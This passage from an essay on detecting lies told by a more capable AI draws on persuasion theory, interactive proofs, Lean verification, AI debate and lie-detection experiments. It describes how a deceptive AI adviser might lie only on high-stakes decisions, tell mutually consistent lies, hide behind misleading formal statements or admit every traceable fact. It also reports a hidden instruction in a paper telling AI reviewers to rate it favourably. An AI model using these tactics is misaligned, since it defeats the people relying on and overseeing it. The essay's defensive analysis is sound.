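| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

When the report points to guilt, the defendant has exactly a 50 percent chance of being guilty. This leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts. (If she didn't, the prosecutor could persuade her by making the report very slightly more accurate.) She convicts 60 people while knowing that only 30 of them are guilty, and the prosecutor has made no false statements. She also knows that he designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

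The investigation benefits only the prosecutor. If the judge acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases, and with his report she is still right in 70, made up of 40 acquittals and 30 convictions.

The prosecutor is limited because the judge's beliefs after the report must average to her prior, the belief she held before it. Here she ends up at 50 percent in 60 percent of cases and at zero in the other 40 percent, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. So if she starts at probability p and acts only at probability t or above, he can get her to act in at most p/t of cases. If she demanded 90 percent certainty, he could get convictions in only a third of cases. If a listener gives a claim a 1 percent chance and would act on it at 50 percent, a speaker can get her to act at most 2 percent of the time. This limit applies to any speaker, however intelligent, if the listener updates correctly and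 knows how the evidence came about.

The prosecutor also benefits because the judge must either convict or acquit. Evidence that lowers her belief in guilt from 30 percent to zero does him no harm, because she was going to acquit anyway. If an investor instead puts in money in proportion to her confidence, a persuader gets the same investment on average whatever evidence he arranges, because any chance of raising her confidence must be balanced by a chance of lowering it. People facing an adviser they don't trust can often get similar protection by making a small commitment first and increasing it as results come in.

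By the definition of deception used here, the prosecutor has not deceived the judge, because she correctly believes there is a 50 percent chance of guilt. He would deceive her if she misunderstood the investigation. If she believed that it wrongly accused only 5 percent of the innocent, a report of guilt would raise her estimate to 90 percent when it should be 50. Kamenica (2019) explicitly assumes that the listener understands how the speaker generated the information.

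The other crucial assumption is that the prosecutor can't hide test results. Suppose he could, and he ordered a test that wrongly indicates guilt for 5 percent of innocent defendants. If he ran it twenty times on each defendant, with independent errors, he would get at least one result indicating guilt for 64 percent of the innocent ones, and he could show the judge only that result. Any limit on how far honest evidence can move her would then no longer apply, because she wouldn't know the evidence had been selected.

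### A guaranteed minimum

In all three models, the listener knows a good deal about the speaker. Game theorists have also studied how well a player can do without knowing anything about the opponent, mainly in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. A minimax strategy makes a player's worst possible outcome as good as it can be. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a strategy if the players may choose their moves at random.

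In rock-paper-scissors, the strategy is to pick each move with probability one third. A player who does this is equally likely to win, lose or tie against any move, so her expected score is zero. An opponent who has studied every game she ever played, or who thinks a million times faster, does no better on average than one who always plays rock. She has to use a die that the opponent can't see or predict, because people are bad at choosing randomly and a good observer could exploit the patterns in their choices. The guarantee applies only to her expected score, so she may still lose several times in a row.

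Chess also has a minimax strategy, but nobody can compute it for a full game, so the stronger player usually wins. A minimax guarantee protects the weaker party only if the strategy is simple enough for her to carry out.

A listener who ignores every message acts on what she already believes, and no message can make her do worse than that. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) notes that in a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives both sides the same payoff as one in which the speaker's messages carry no information. Any message that helped the listener would hurt the speaker, so he wouldn't send it, and she loses nothing by ignoring him. The result doesn't extend to cases where the two sides rank the outcomes in opposite order but differ in how much they care about each, since they may then gain from talking. Ignoring messages also won't protect her if the AI can change her circumstances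 directly, for instance by moving her money.

Scott Alexander defends something close to this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the essay from which Ceglowski took the story about crank histories. A friend in business had complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments, by which he meant accepting a valid argument's conclusion even when it is unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander thinks most people are right not to have this skill, because they can't tell good arguments from bad ones when the arguer is skilled enough.

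Under Bayes's rule, the strength of a convincing case as evidence depends on how much more often the speaker can produce one for a true claim than for a false one. If an ordinary advocate can do so for 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, a convincing case should multiply the listener's odds that the claim is true by four. If a much more capable advocate can do so for 99 percent and 98 percent, it should multiply those odds by only about 1.01. So the better an AI is at arguing for any claim, true or false, the less its arguments should move a listener who knows how good it is. She might still take its advice because it has been honest before, but she would then be relying on its track record, and she can estimate how much trust that record justifies.

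### The price of refusal

Suppose an adviser is honest 95 percent of the time. A listener gains 10 by following honest advice and loses 300 by following a lie. If she trusts the adviser, her expected payoff is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 = −5.5, so she should not trust it. If something caps the loss at 100, her expected payoff is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so she should. In general, she should trust the adviser when its honesty rate is above L/(L + G), where L is the possible loss and G the possible gain.

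| Loss from a lie | Expected result of trusting | Honesty rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +4.5 | 90.9% |
| 190 | 0 | 95.0% |
| 300 | −5.5 | 96.8% |
| 10,000 | −490.5 | 99.9% |

When the loss is 100, a listener who refuses on principle gives up 4.5 on every decision in exchange for her guaranteed minimum.

One way to make trust worthwhile is to cap the possible loss, as banks do with transfer limits. Another is to check the advice. If a check reduces the payoff by 1, catches four lies in five and never rejects honest advice, then checking and trusting only advice that passes has an expected value of 9.5 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 300 − 1 = 5.5, even with the full loss of 300 at stake. Trusting without the check has an expected loss of 5.5.

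The 95 percent figure is the weak point in this arithmetic. The listener usually estimates it from past advice, most of which concerned small matters. An adviser that plans to lie only when the stakes are high, like the politician's AI described earlier, can have a perfect record until a high-stakes decision comes up. The listener needs the honesty rate for decisions of this size, and she may have seen very few of them.

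### Many lies

The earlier example of a long series of lies assumed that each lie independently had a 1 percent chance of being exposed. If that chance is 2 percent, the probability that the listener catches at least one of 100 lies is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. The probability that she has caught at least one passes 50 percent at the 35th lie. If she can raise the chance per lie to 5 percent, the probability of catching at least one of the 100 is more than 99 percent.

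These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each lie is detected or missed independently of the others. Suppose that one listener in ten checks and catches 20 percent of the lies she is told, while the other nine never check. The average chance of detection per lie is still 2 percent. But the listener who checks will almost certainly catch at least one of a hundred lies, and the others will catch none, so the overall chance of exposure is about 10 percent instead of 87 percent. A listener who has missed ninety-nine lies is almost certainly one who never checks, so the hundredth adds almost no risk.

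A capable deceiver would try to bring about this situation, in which one gap in the listener's checks hides every lie. It can learn early which records the listener consults and then lie only about things those records don't cover. It can also tell lies that support each other, so that a listener who checks one against another finds that they agree.

Independence can also fail in ways that help the listener, because two lies can contradict each other. A hundred lies form 4,950 pairs. If each pair had a one in ten thousand chance of producing a contradiction that the listener noticed, she would have about a 39 percent chance of noticing at least one, without any outside evidence. A fast AI could use its extra time to avoid many of these contradictions. It has less control over lies told to different people who later compare what they heard, unless it knows what each of them has seen.

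Exposure also has to come before the scheme succeeds. If each lie has a 2 percent chance of exposing the deceiver, it tells an average of 49 lies before the one that does. That risk would probably ruin a scheme that needs hundreds of lies, but a scheme that needs only one succeeds 98 percent of the time.

### Listeners who misjudge the speaker

The listener in these models knows what the speaker wants, or at least how likely each possibility is. Real listeners may be wrong about it. If the client in the earlier example thinks her adviser's bias is 0.1 but it is really 0.2, she still holds 15 percent in stocks after "low" and 65 percent after "high". But he now says "high" whenever θ is above 0.2, so θ actually averages 0.10 after "low" and 0.60 after "high". On average, she holds five percentage points too much in stocks after either message, so the errors don't cancel out.

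A more trusting client, who believed the adviser was honest and accepted his exact figures, would end up 20 points too high over most of the scale. Listening only for "low" or "high" limits the damage. Even if the adviser wanted her to hold as much stock as possible, his best option would be to say "high" every time, which would leave her at 65 percent, on average 15 points too high. A client who let him choose anything up to 90 percent would end up at 90 every time, on average 40 points too high. Letting him choose up to a limit served her best when she knew his bias, but it is the worse of these two policies when she is badly wrong about it, and people are currently quite unsure what AI systems are aiming at.

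Economists have studied some milder versions of the problem. Blume and colleagues summarize a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the listener is unsure of the speaker's bias but assigns the right probability to each possibility. Some well-meaning speakers in that model can still convey the exact truth. Blume and colleagues also describe a model by Olszewski in which the listener has private information of her own and the speaker reveals everything if he cares enough about seeming honest.

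The assumption that everyone reasons perfectly is harder to relax. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) proves that, with finitely many situations and actions, even approximating the best cheap-talk equilibrium for the speaker is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. The adviser and his client could solve their problem with a line of algebra, but a realistic problem could be too hard for both of them. A much more capable AI might get closer to the answer than the person does, and the models don't show who would then gain.

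Listeners may also fail to consider the truth as a possibility. In the forum post *Bayesian persuasion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli applied the prosecutor model to persuasive AI and expected that listing all the possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. A judge knows that the defendant is either guilty or innocent, but a board considering a merger on an AI's advice has no complete list of possible outcomes. The rule that beliefs must average to the prior does not protect the board from an outcome to which it never assigned a probability.

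Grossman knew that some true statements are useless to the person who hears them. A patient would need about four years of medical training to understand a doctor's research on ulcers. She can understand the claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but she can't verify it. Claims that the listener can check, such as some mathematical proofs, may solve part of this problem. Grossman's solution was a warranty. A buyer who can't judge how well a car is built can easily see whether it breaks down, so the seller can promise to pay if it does. The buyer can treat anything less than a full warranty as a warning. The board could ask whoever supplies the AI to cover its losses if the merger fails. That works if the failure shows up while the supplier still exists and the losses are small enough for it to pay.

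## Theory of checking a stronger reasoner's claims

In the economists' models, the speaker and the listener reasoned equally well and differed only in what they knew. Computer scientists have studied cases where one side can compute far more than the other. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the interactive proof, in which a prover who has unlimited computing power and may be lying exchanges messages with a verifier who has limited power and follows the rules. The proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince her of a false one, except with some small probability.

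Soundness holds against every possible prover, including those with tricks nobody has thought of. Where a sound interactive proof exists, a wider gap in intelligence between the prover and the verifier therefore doesn't make deception easier.

### Two balls and a coin

A color-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a man tells her that one is red and the other green. She shows him which ball is in which hand, puts both behind her back and tosses a coin where he can't see it. If it lands heads, she swaps the balls. Then she shows them again and asks him whether she swapped them.

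If the balls differ in color, he can see the answer. If they are identical, nothing he sees depends on the coin, so he can only guess. A liar would guess right ten rounds in a row one time in 1,024, and twenty in a row about one time in a million.

As in rock-paper-scissors, faster thinking doesn't help against a hidden random choice. The woman is protected because she knows whether she swapped the balls and he doesn't. If he can see the swap in a mirror behind her or predict her pattern, he can pass every round with two identical balls.

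Also, the test shows only that the man can tell the balls apart, not that their colors differ. If both balls are red but one has a scratch she hasn't noticed, he can answer correctly every time, and she will wrongly conclude that the colors differ. A more capable, more observant liar is more likely to notice that the test doesn't quite match the claim.

### A sum too long to add up

Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that interactive proofs can settle any question that a computer could answer, however long it took, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Computer scientists write this result as IP = PSPACE. One such question is whether White can force a win in a chess-like game on a very large board, if the rules limit the number of moves to some fixed power of the board's size. A player far too weak to find the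 winning strategy could establish that it exists by questioning someone she doesn't trust.

The main technique checks claims about long sums. Suppose a formula depends on 100 switches, each set to 0 or 1, and the prover claims to know the formula's total over all 2¹⁰⁰ settings (about 10³⁰). Suppose also that the formula can also be evaluated when a switch takes other whole-number values, and that it is at most quadratic in each switch.

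1. The prover sends a quadratic curve that supposedly gives, for any value of the first switch, the total over the other 99. The verifier checks that the curve's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total.
2. If that total is false, the curve must be false too. Two different quadratics agree in at most two places, so the verifier picks one of about a billion values at random and makes the prover defend the curve's value there.
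3. They repeat this for each remaining switch. After 100 rounds every switch has a value, and the verifier works out the formula once for herself.

A false total passes the check only if, in some round, she picks a random value where the true and false curves agree. Over 100 rounds, the chance of that is at most one in five million. She can announce each value once she has picked it, as long as the prover didn't know it when he sent the curve.

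But even an honest prover has to know the totals, and computing them may be beyond any machine that could exist. Shamir's theorem shows how much a weak verifier could check if a prover could compute them.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A written proof is a simpler case, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier reads it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps. Lean, the most popular program for this among mathematicians, relies on a small trusted core called the kernel. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) notes that other programs can check Lean's proofs independently.

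The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so the author's charm and reputation make no difference. An AI reviewer is easier to influence. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a preprint containing a hidden instruction for any AI reading it to review it favorably. Nick Brown, who looks for misconduct in research papers, found the instruction in a figure, in tiny type that matched the color of the graph.

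Computers can also check proofs that nobody could read. Hales writes that people needed about 20 work-years to produce the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns how densely spheres can be packed. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes his attempt to check it in a post on his blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had isolated the code from the rest of his machine because code written by an AI could in theory delete his files.

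Formal checking can catch mistakes that human readers missed. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published human argument while producing a 43.1-million-line formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and had to take another route (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*).

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. About 45 percent came with Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. All three withdrawals came from one error, with no sign that it was deliberate, so they are weak evidence of how often unchecked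 papers are wrong. But Lean's kernel rejects proofs with this kind of error, whether it is accidental or deliberate.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof assistant's kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but somebody still has to check that this is the statement people care about. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A deceiver couldn't use that mistake, since nobody can prove a false statement, and would instead want a statement that is trivially true. The university notes *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* contain a theorem named "primes are odd" that applies only to prime numbers equal to 4. No prime equals 4, so the theorem is trivially true and the kernel accepts its proof, even though it doesn't show that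 any prime is odd.

An expert would spot either error in seconds, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. For the classification of finite simple groups, Buzzard counts about 5,600 crucial lines, and he hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the ones that define the most unusual groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the AI company Axiom proved it. The proof is good evidence against an accidental error, because a mistake in one definition would probably have made the theorem false. It is weaker evidence against deception, because a deceiver could choose the definitions to suit the proof.

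Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Buzzard later found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, presents a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorem in these cases, but a reader who is truthfully told "this paper comes with machine-checked code" could easily believe that it does.

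The listener is safest when she writes the statement herself. Comparator, a tool listed on Lean's package directory, Reservoir, checks a submitted proof against a statement she fixed in advance and allows only the axioms she approved. It can also run the proof through a second kernel, which is a useful precaution because, as Buzzard notes, Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness and may have others.

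### Claims with no proof to demand

Most of what people ask an adviser can't be formalized in Lean. If an AI says it recommended a supplier because of the price, a proof that the supplier is the cheapest wouldn't show that price was the reason. A ten-year forecast can't be proved today, even if it is correct. The politician described earlier had only ambiguous evidence against her adviser.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano divide knowledge roughly into what comes from step-by-step reasoning and what comes from learning patterns in data. They think experts are often justified in being 90 percent confident of an answer even when they can't, in a reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could check at every step. A doctor who has seen ten thousand scans may be right that a shadow is harmless but have little evidence to offer besides that experience. If an AI has learned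 in the same way, a listener who demands a proof will reject its honest judgments as well as its lies.

### Arguments too long to search

Even step-by-step arguments can be too long to check. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AIs debate in front of a human judge. One makes a claim, and the other attacks its weakest part. They argue about that part in more and more detail until they reach a point simple enough for the judge to decide. In a dispute about a large piece of software, for instance, the judge might only have to check which version of a library is installed. Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters had unlimited computing power, a judge could use debate to settle problems far beyond her ability.

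In 2020, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics and other questions. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate.

Suppose, for example, that a debater claims 8,051 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 45 and none from 46 to 89. An opponent can refute this by pointing to 83, a factor in the second range. Now suppose the debater makes the same kind of claim about a 617-digit number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. Both debaters then know that one of the ranges must contain a factor, but nobody has published a practical way to find out which. The opponent can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest opponent could also say about a correct proof.

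Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a real judge, who could learn that factoring is hard and that failing to find a factor therefore means little. Their physics examples worry them more. In these, the dishonest debater builds an argument by picking many relevant claims, each with about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, and arguing for all of them. Several of the claims are false, but the debater doesn't know which ones.

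The deceiver's advantage here is that the flaw is hard for anyone to find, including the deceiver. This limits how much a second AI can help the listener. An equally capable helper may be certain that the argument is wrong and still be unable to show her where.

Checking random steps works only for some arguments. If an argument has 10,000 steps and one fatal flaw, checking 100 steps at random finds the flaw 1 percent of the time. If it would take at least 1,000 flawed steps to undermine the conclusion, the same 100 checks will almost certainly find a flaw in a bad argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are short or robust enough to check this way, and they believe many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments.

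### Letting the critic give odds

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partial remedy in which the critic no longer has to find the flaw. A prover breaks the claim into smaller claims, and an estimator says how likely each combination of them is to be true. The prover then chooses one of these to pursue, and earns points for correctly saying whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The process repeats until a human judges the last claim.

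In the prime-number case, the prover might split the possible factors into ten ranges and claim that each contains no factor. The estimator can reply that exactly one range contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. This is consistent with the number not being prime, and it gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover can't earn much reward because it doesn't know which range contains the factor.

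Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can avoid losing on average to a dishonest prover, using not much more computation than the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only under two assumptions. It must be able to answer every smaller claim that comes up, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts can't overturn the whole. If 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, a majority still supports the drug even if nine of those 40 are wrong. But if an argument needs 100 independent steps to be correct and the estimator gives each a 99 percent chance, the conclusion has only a 37 percent chance of being true, and the prover gains almost nothing by showing that any one step is sound. The method rejects such arguments even when they are correct.

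The proof has other limits. The computation the estimator needs rises steeply with the number of smaller claims at each split. One factor in the bound is 128 for two claims and over 10 billion for ten. The estimator must also be able to consult the prover's own model, and the human must judge the final claim correctly. Most importantly, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so an adviser that lies only when the stakes are high could still satisfy it.

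An earlier version of the theorem also had a mistake, a wrong definition of stability, which three of the coauthors found and fixed.

Even methods like this cannot catch every deception. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, someone can plant flaws in a program or trained model that no practical test will reveal.

### Who chooses the claim

Suppose a woman asks an AI whether to sign a loan agreement. If it says that clause 14 fixes the interest rate for ten years, she can check by reading the clause. But to check a claim that nothing in the other sixty pages should worry her, she would have to read them all and know what to worry about. A capable deceiver will keep its easily checked statements true and lie where checking is hard.

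Being much more intelligent therefore does little to help an AI get away with a false statement that the listener chose and can demand proof of. It helps much more with a false overall judgment, a long and fragile argument, or a misleading selection of true facts. The woman can sometimes replace a claim that is hard to check with one that is easier to check. She could ask the lender to sign a one-page list of every charge and agree that no others apply. She would then know what the loan will cost without needing the AI's opinion of the sixty pages.

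## Experiments on how people detect other people's lies

A listener who can't check a claim may still try to judge whether the speaker is lying. Psychologists have tested how well people do this since at least 1941. Their experiments show what gives liars away, though a faster or cleverer liar would show only some of the same signs. The liars in these experiments are human and usually no more intelligent than the people judging them, so the results don't directly show how well anyone would detect lies from a far more capable AI.

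### Slightly better than guessing

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports covering 24,483 judges and 4,435 speakers. In a typical experiment, 41 people, mostly college students, each watched 16 strangers talk for just under a minute and decided which were lying. Usually, half of the statements were lies. The judges had no training or equipment and no way to look anything up.

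Judges were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They recognized 47 percent of the lies (the hit rate) and mistook 39 percent of the truths for lies (the false-alarm rate), so they were only eight percentage points more likely to call a speaker a liar when the speaker was lying. Bond and DePaulo point out that many well-known effects in social psychology are smaller than this, so the ability is real, but it isn't much use for deciding whether to believe a particular person.

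Groups of judges who caught more lies also tended to accuse more people who were telling the truth. The groups differed mainly in how suspicious they were, and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths.

Outside the laboratory, far fewer than half of all statements are lies, which makes the judges' accusations much less reliable. If 10 of 1,000 statements are lies, a judge with these rates catches about 5 of them and wrongly flags about 386 of the 990 truths.

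| Lies among 1,000 statements | Lies caught | Truths called lies | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 235 | 195 | 55% |
| 100 | 47 | 351 | 12% |
| 10 | 5 | 386 | 1% |

If 10 of 1,000 statements are lies, the judge is right about 609 of them, while someone who believed everything would be right about 990. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data partly because nearly all the experiments used an unrealistic 50-50 split of truths and lies. A person who asked a mostly honest AI fifty questions a day and judged its answers with the same accuracy would reject about twenty honest answers every day and miss more than half of the lies.

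A careful person would be only a little worse at detecting lies if she had only text to go on. *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, published in January 2026, describes an experiment in which some participants watched recordings, others only listened, and others read transcripts. All three groups judged truths better than lies, and the format made no significant difference.

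### Belief as the default

The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains these results with truth-default theory. In IAI's *When to believe lies*, Levine writes that people are normally honest unless they have a reason not to be, and that listeners believe them unless something triggers suspicion. Until then, listeners don't think about whether a statement is true. This default makes communication efficient, but it also makes people sometimes easy to fool.

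*How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) lists what the theory counts as triggers, including an obvious motive to lie, behavior that people associate with liars, contradictions, a clash with something the listener knows, and a warning from someone else. A very capable AI could avoid looking nervous and could probably avoid most contradictions. It has less control over what the listener already knows or what other people tell her. It is harder to predict whether she would see a motive, because people know why a car salesman might lie, but many have no idea whether an AI would have a reason to.

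The psychologist Chris Street has proposed a rival theory, the adaptive lie detector account, which treats belief as an informed guess. If listeners have no evidence about a statement, they base the guess on how honest people generally are. Once they get specific evidence, such as a photograph at the Eiffel Tower of a man who claims never to have been to France, they use that instead. Levine and Street compare the two theories in *Lie–truth judgments* and find that they predict much the same behavior.

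Both theories suggest that deciding to be suspicious does little to help a person detect lies. Suspicious judges catch more lies but also reject more truths, so their overall accuracy hardly changes. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, a 2025 paper, describes large replication studies that found no relationship between how trusting people are and how well they detect lies. Trusting people believed more of both the lies and the truths. The careful listener described earlier does better because she relies on evidence rather than suspicion.

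### Does intelligence help?

According to an essay from the National Communication Association, police officers do no better than college students in these experiments, and a person's age, sex, experience and intelligence make little difference to how well they detect lies. But in Science News' *Lie defectives*, the psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman maintain that a few psychotherapists are very good at spotting lies about feelings, and some police officers at spotting lies about crimes.

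Short tests make it hard to identify people who are unusually good at detecting lies. If everyone had exactly a 54 percent chance of judging each statement correctly, about 7 people in 100 would still get at least 12 out of 16 right by luck. Bond and DePaulo developed a statistical correction for this and concluded in 2008 that real differences in skill between judges are tiny. The verdict depended more on how believable the speaker seemed, whether lying or telling the truth, than on any difference between judges.

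*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports that judges strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). This is more worrying for people who deal with AI, because a fluent AI that always has an answer ready will seldom seem incompetent. *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies* (2026) notes that people tend to be overconfident about spotting lies and that their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. This makes it hard for judges to learn from experience that they are too trusting.

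There is less evidence about whether intelligent people are better liars. The college students who tell most of the lies in these experiments are probably more intelligent on average than the suspects in police interviews, but they have much less at stake, so comparing the two groups shows little about how intelligence affects lying.

The gap in ability is clearer when adults judge children, though it favors the judge. Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* summarizes a 2017 meta-analysis by Gongola, Scurich and Quas of 45 experiments, in which 7,893 adults judged 1,858 children aged 3 to 15. The adults were right 54 percent of the time. They recognized 47.5 percent of the lies, no better than chance, and believed 63.8 percent of the truths. Teachers, social workers and police officers did only slightly better than other adults.

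*Detecting Deception in Children* (Gongola, 2016) describes a common version of the experiment, in which a researcher tells a child not to look at a tempting toy, then leaves the child alone with it. Most children look, and most of those who look deny it. Adults then watch short recordings and try to pick out the liars.

The children's age had no clear effect across all the experiments. But in the five that compared three age groups, adults did better with the youngest children than with the oldest. Many of the interviews lasted only seconds and consisted of yes-or-no questions. Gongola also told Live Science, for *Adults Usually Can't Catch Kids in a Lie*, that most of the adults didn't know the children, and that parents or teachers who knew them might have done better.

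The adults were much better at reasoning than a four-year-old, but they had almost no evidence to reason from. In some versions, the researcher also asks the child to guess what the toy was. If a child claims not to have looked and then answers "Buzz Lightyear", the adult has some evidence that the child looked.

Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, found much the same when AI models were the judges. They gave four models 700 statements, including hotel reviews, court testimony and interviews with students suspected of cheating. Some models could also consult the main writings on one of seven theories of deception. Across 39,200 judgments, the models were right 54.6 percent of the time. Depending on the theory, they judged 32 to 88 percent of the statements to be true, but their accuracy varied only from 51 to 59 percent. These weren't the strongest models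 of 2026, and a better one might be more accurate. Still, the result gives little reason to hope that a helper AI could spot lies just by reading them.

The most likely explanation is that lying leaves few visible signs. In a review of 158 possible cues, such as gestures and features of speech, most were unrelated to lying and the rest were only weakly related. This also limits how much a better liar could gain. If a liar came across exactly like an average honest speaker, judges would identify 39 percent of the lies instead of 47 percent. A liar who seemed more honest than honest people could lower that figure further, and an AI that had practiced on enough listeners might manage this. But judges already miss most lies told by ordinary college students, so even a perfect performance would remove only a weak defense.

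### How lies come to light

When people discover a lie in daily life, it is usually through evidence or a confession rather than because the liar looked guilty. Sánchez and colleagues describe a 2002 study in which Park, Levine and others asked college students to recall a lie they had detected and how they had found out. Most of the students had learned of the lie from other people, physical evidence, a confession or a conflict with something they knew. They often found out hours, weeks or months after the lie.

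Several research groups have repeated the study. Across four of these replications, 82 percent of the clues people reported were unrelated to the liar's behavior while lying, and 17 percent were related to it. One later study did not find this difference.

To avoid relying on old memories, Sánchez and colleagues asked 25 students to fill in a survey whenever they detected a lie during a ten-week period. The students reported 67 lies, and in 41 cases they had suspected nothing before they discovered the lie. For those 41 lies, they listed 58 clues, 48 of which were not about behavior.

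| Clue that exposed an unsuspected lie | Times reported |
|---|---|
| Evidence, such as a photograph or message | 22 |
| Conflict with something the student knew | 11 |
| Information from someone else | 9 |
| Confession | 5 |
| The liar's reputation for honesty or dishonesty | 1 |
| The liar's behavior | 10 |

The sample was small, and the students could report only the lies they caught, so these studies can't show what share of lies people detect.

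Laboratory experiments support the same conclusion without that problem, because the researchers know who lied. Sánchez and colleagues describe eight experiments by Blair and others in which judges were right 57 percent of the time from behavior alone and 75 percent when they also had relevant background information. In an experiment by Bond and others, judges were right 51 percent of the time when they saw only the speakers' behavior, 97 percent when they knew only what each speaker stood to gain by lying or telling the truth, and 76 percent when they had both kinds of information. Judges who knew what the speakers stood to gain were therefore less accurate when they also saw the speakers' behavior.

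Outside information often arrives late. In the ten-week study, students detected only 43 percent of the lies within ten minutes. A lie discovered a month later may already have had its effect, in which case it doesn't count as detected under the definition used here.

### Keeping quiet about the evidence

Levine and others have argued that the usual experiments are unrealistic because the judge only watches. They would rather test questioners who actively try to extract the truth, as Jarrett (2014) explains in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*. But questioning alone doesn't help much. When Swedish psychologists asked 30 experienced criminal investigators to interrogate mock suspects however they liked, the investigators correctly judged whether the suspects were lying 56.7 percent of the time. They were just as accurate when they watched a colleague's interrogation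 on video.

The same research group then studied interviews in which the questioner has evidence that the suspect doesn't know about. In one experiment, guilty students stole money from a briefcase in a shop, while innocent students had a harmless reason to visit the shop and touch the briefcase, so witnesses and fingerprints pointed to both groups. When interviewers revealed this evidence at the start, guilty students worked it into their stories, and people who watched the recordings were right 42 percent of the time. When interviewers kept it until the end, guilty students tended to leave out the briefcase or deny having been there, and viewers were right 61 percent of the time.

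The researchers later turned this into a technique called strategic use of evidence and taught it to police trainees in about three hours. A trained interviewer first asks the suspect for an account in their own words, then asks questions related to the evidence without revealing it. If a witness saw the suspect's car near the crime, for example, the interviewer asks whether the suspect has a car and where it was that day. The interviewer mentions the witness only after these questions.

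In an experiment published in 2006, 82 trainees each interviewed one mock suspect, and half of the trainees had taken the course. The trained group was right about roughly 35 of 41 suspects (85.4 percent), and the untrained group about 23 of 41 (56.1 percent). The difference was large, but the experiment was fairly small. A related course, which taught trainees to question people about their plans instead of their past actions, produced a smaller gain, 65 percent against 55, which could have been due to chance. Plans may be harder to test in this way because there is often little evidence about them yet.

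The technique depends on suspects not knowing what the interviewer can prove. The trainees succeeded because the suspects had to choose what to deny without that knowledge. The course didn't cover what liars look like, and the trainees didn't become better at reading faces.

A more intelligent liar could choose a better story. The thief is safest telling the same story as the innocent student, which means admitting to being in the shop and touching the briefcase, giving a harmless reason, and denying only the theft. An AI with plenty of time could identify everything that might have left a trace and admit to all of it. It would then contradict the evidence only if the interviewer had evidence with no innocent explanation, such as a recording of the theft.

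Admitting so much is also risky. Suppose an AI wants a company to hire a supplier that it secretly favors, and it has already exchanged messages with that supplier. If it denies the contact, a manager who has seen the messages will catch it. But if it admits the contact in case she has seen them, she may ask someone else to choose the supplier. More thinking helps the AI estimate which risk is greater, but it can't eliminate both.

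### Giving the liar too much to think about

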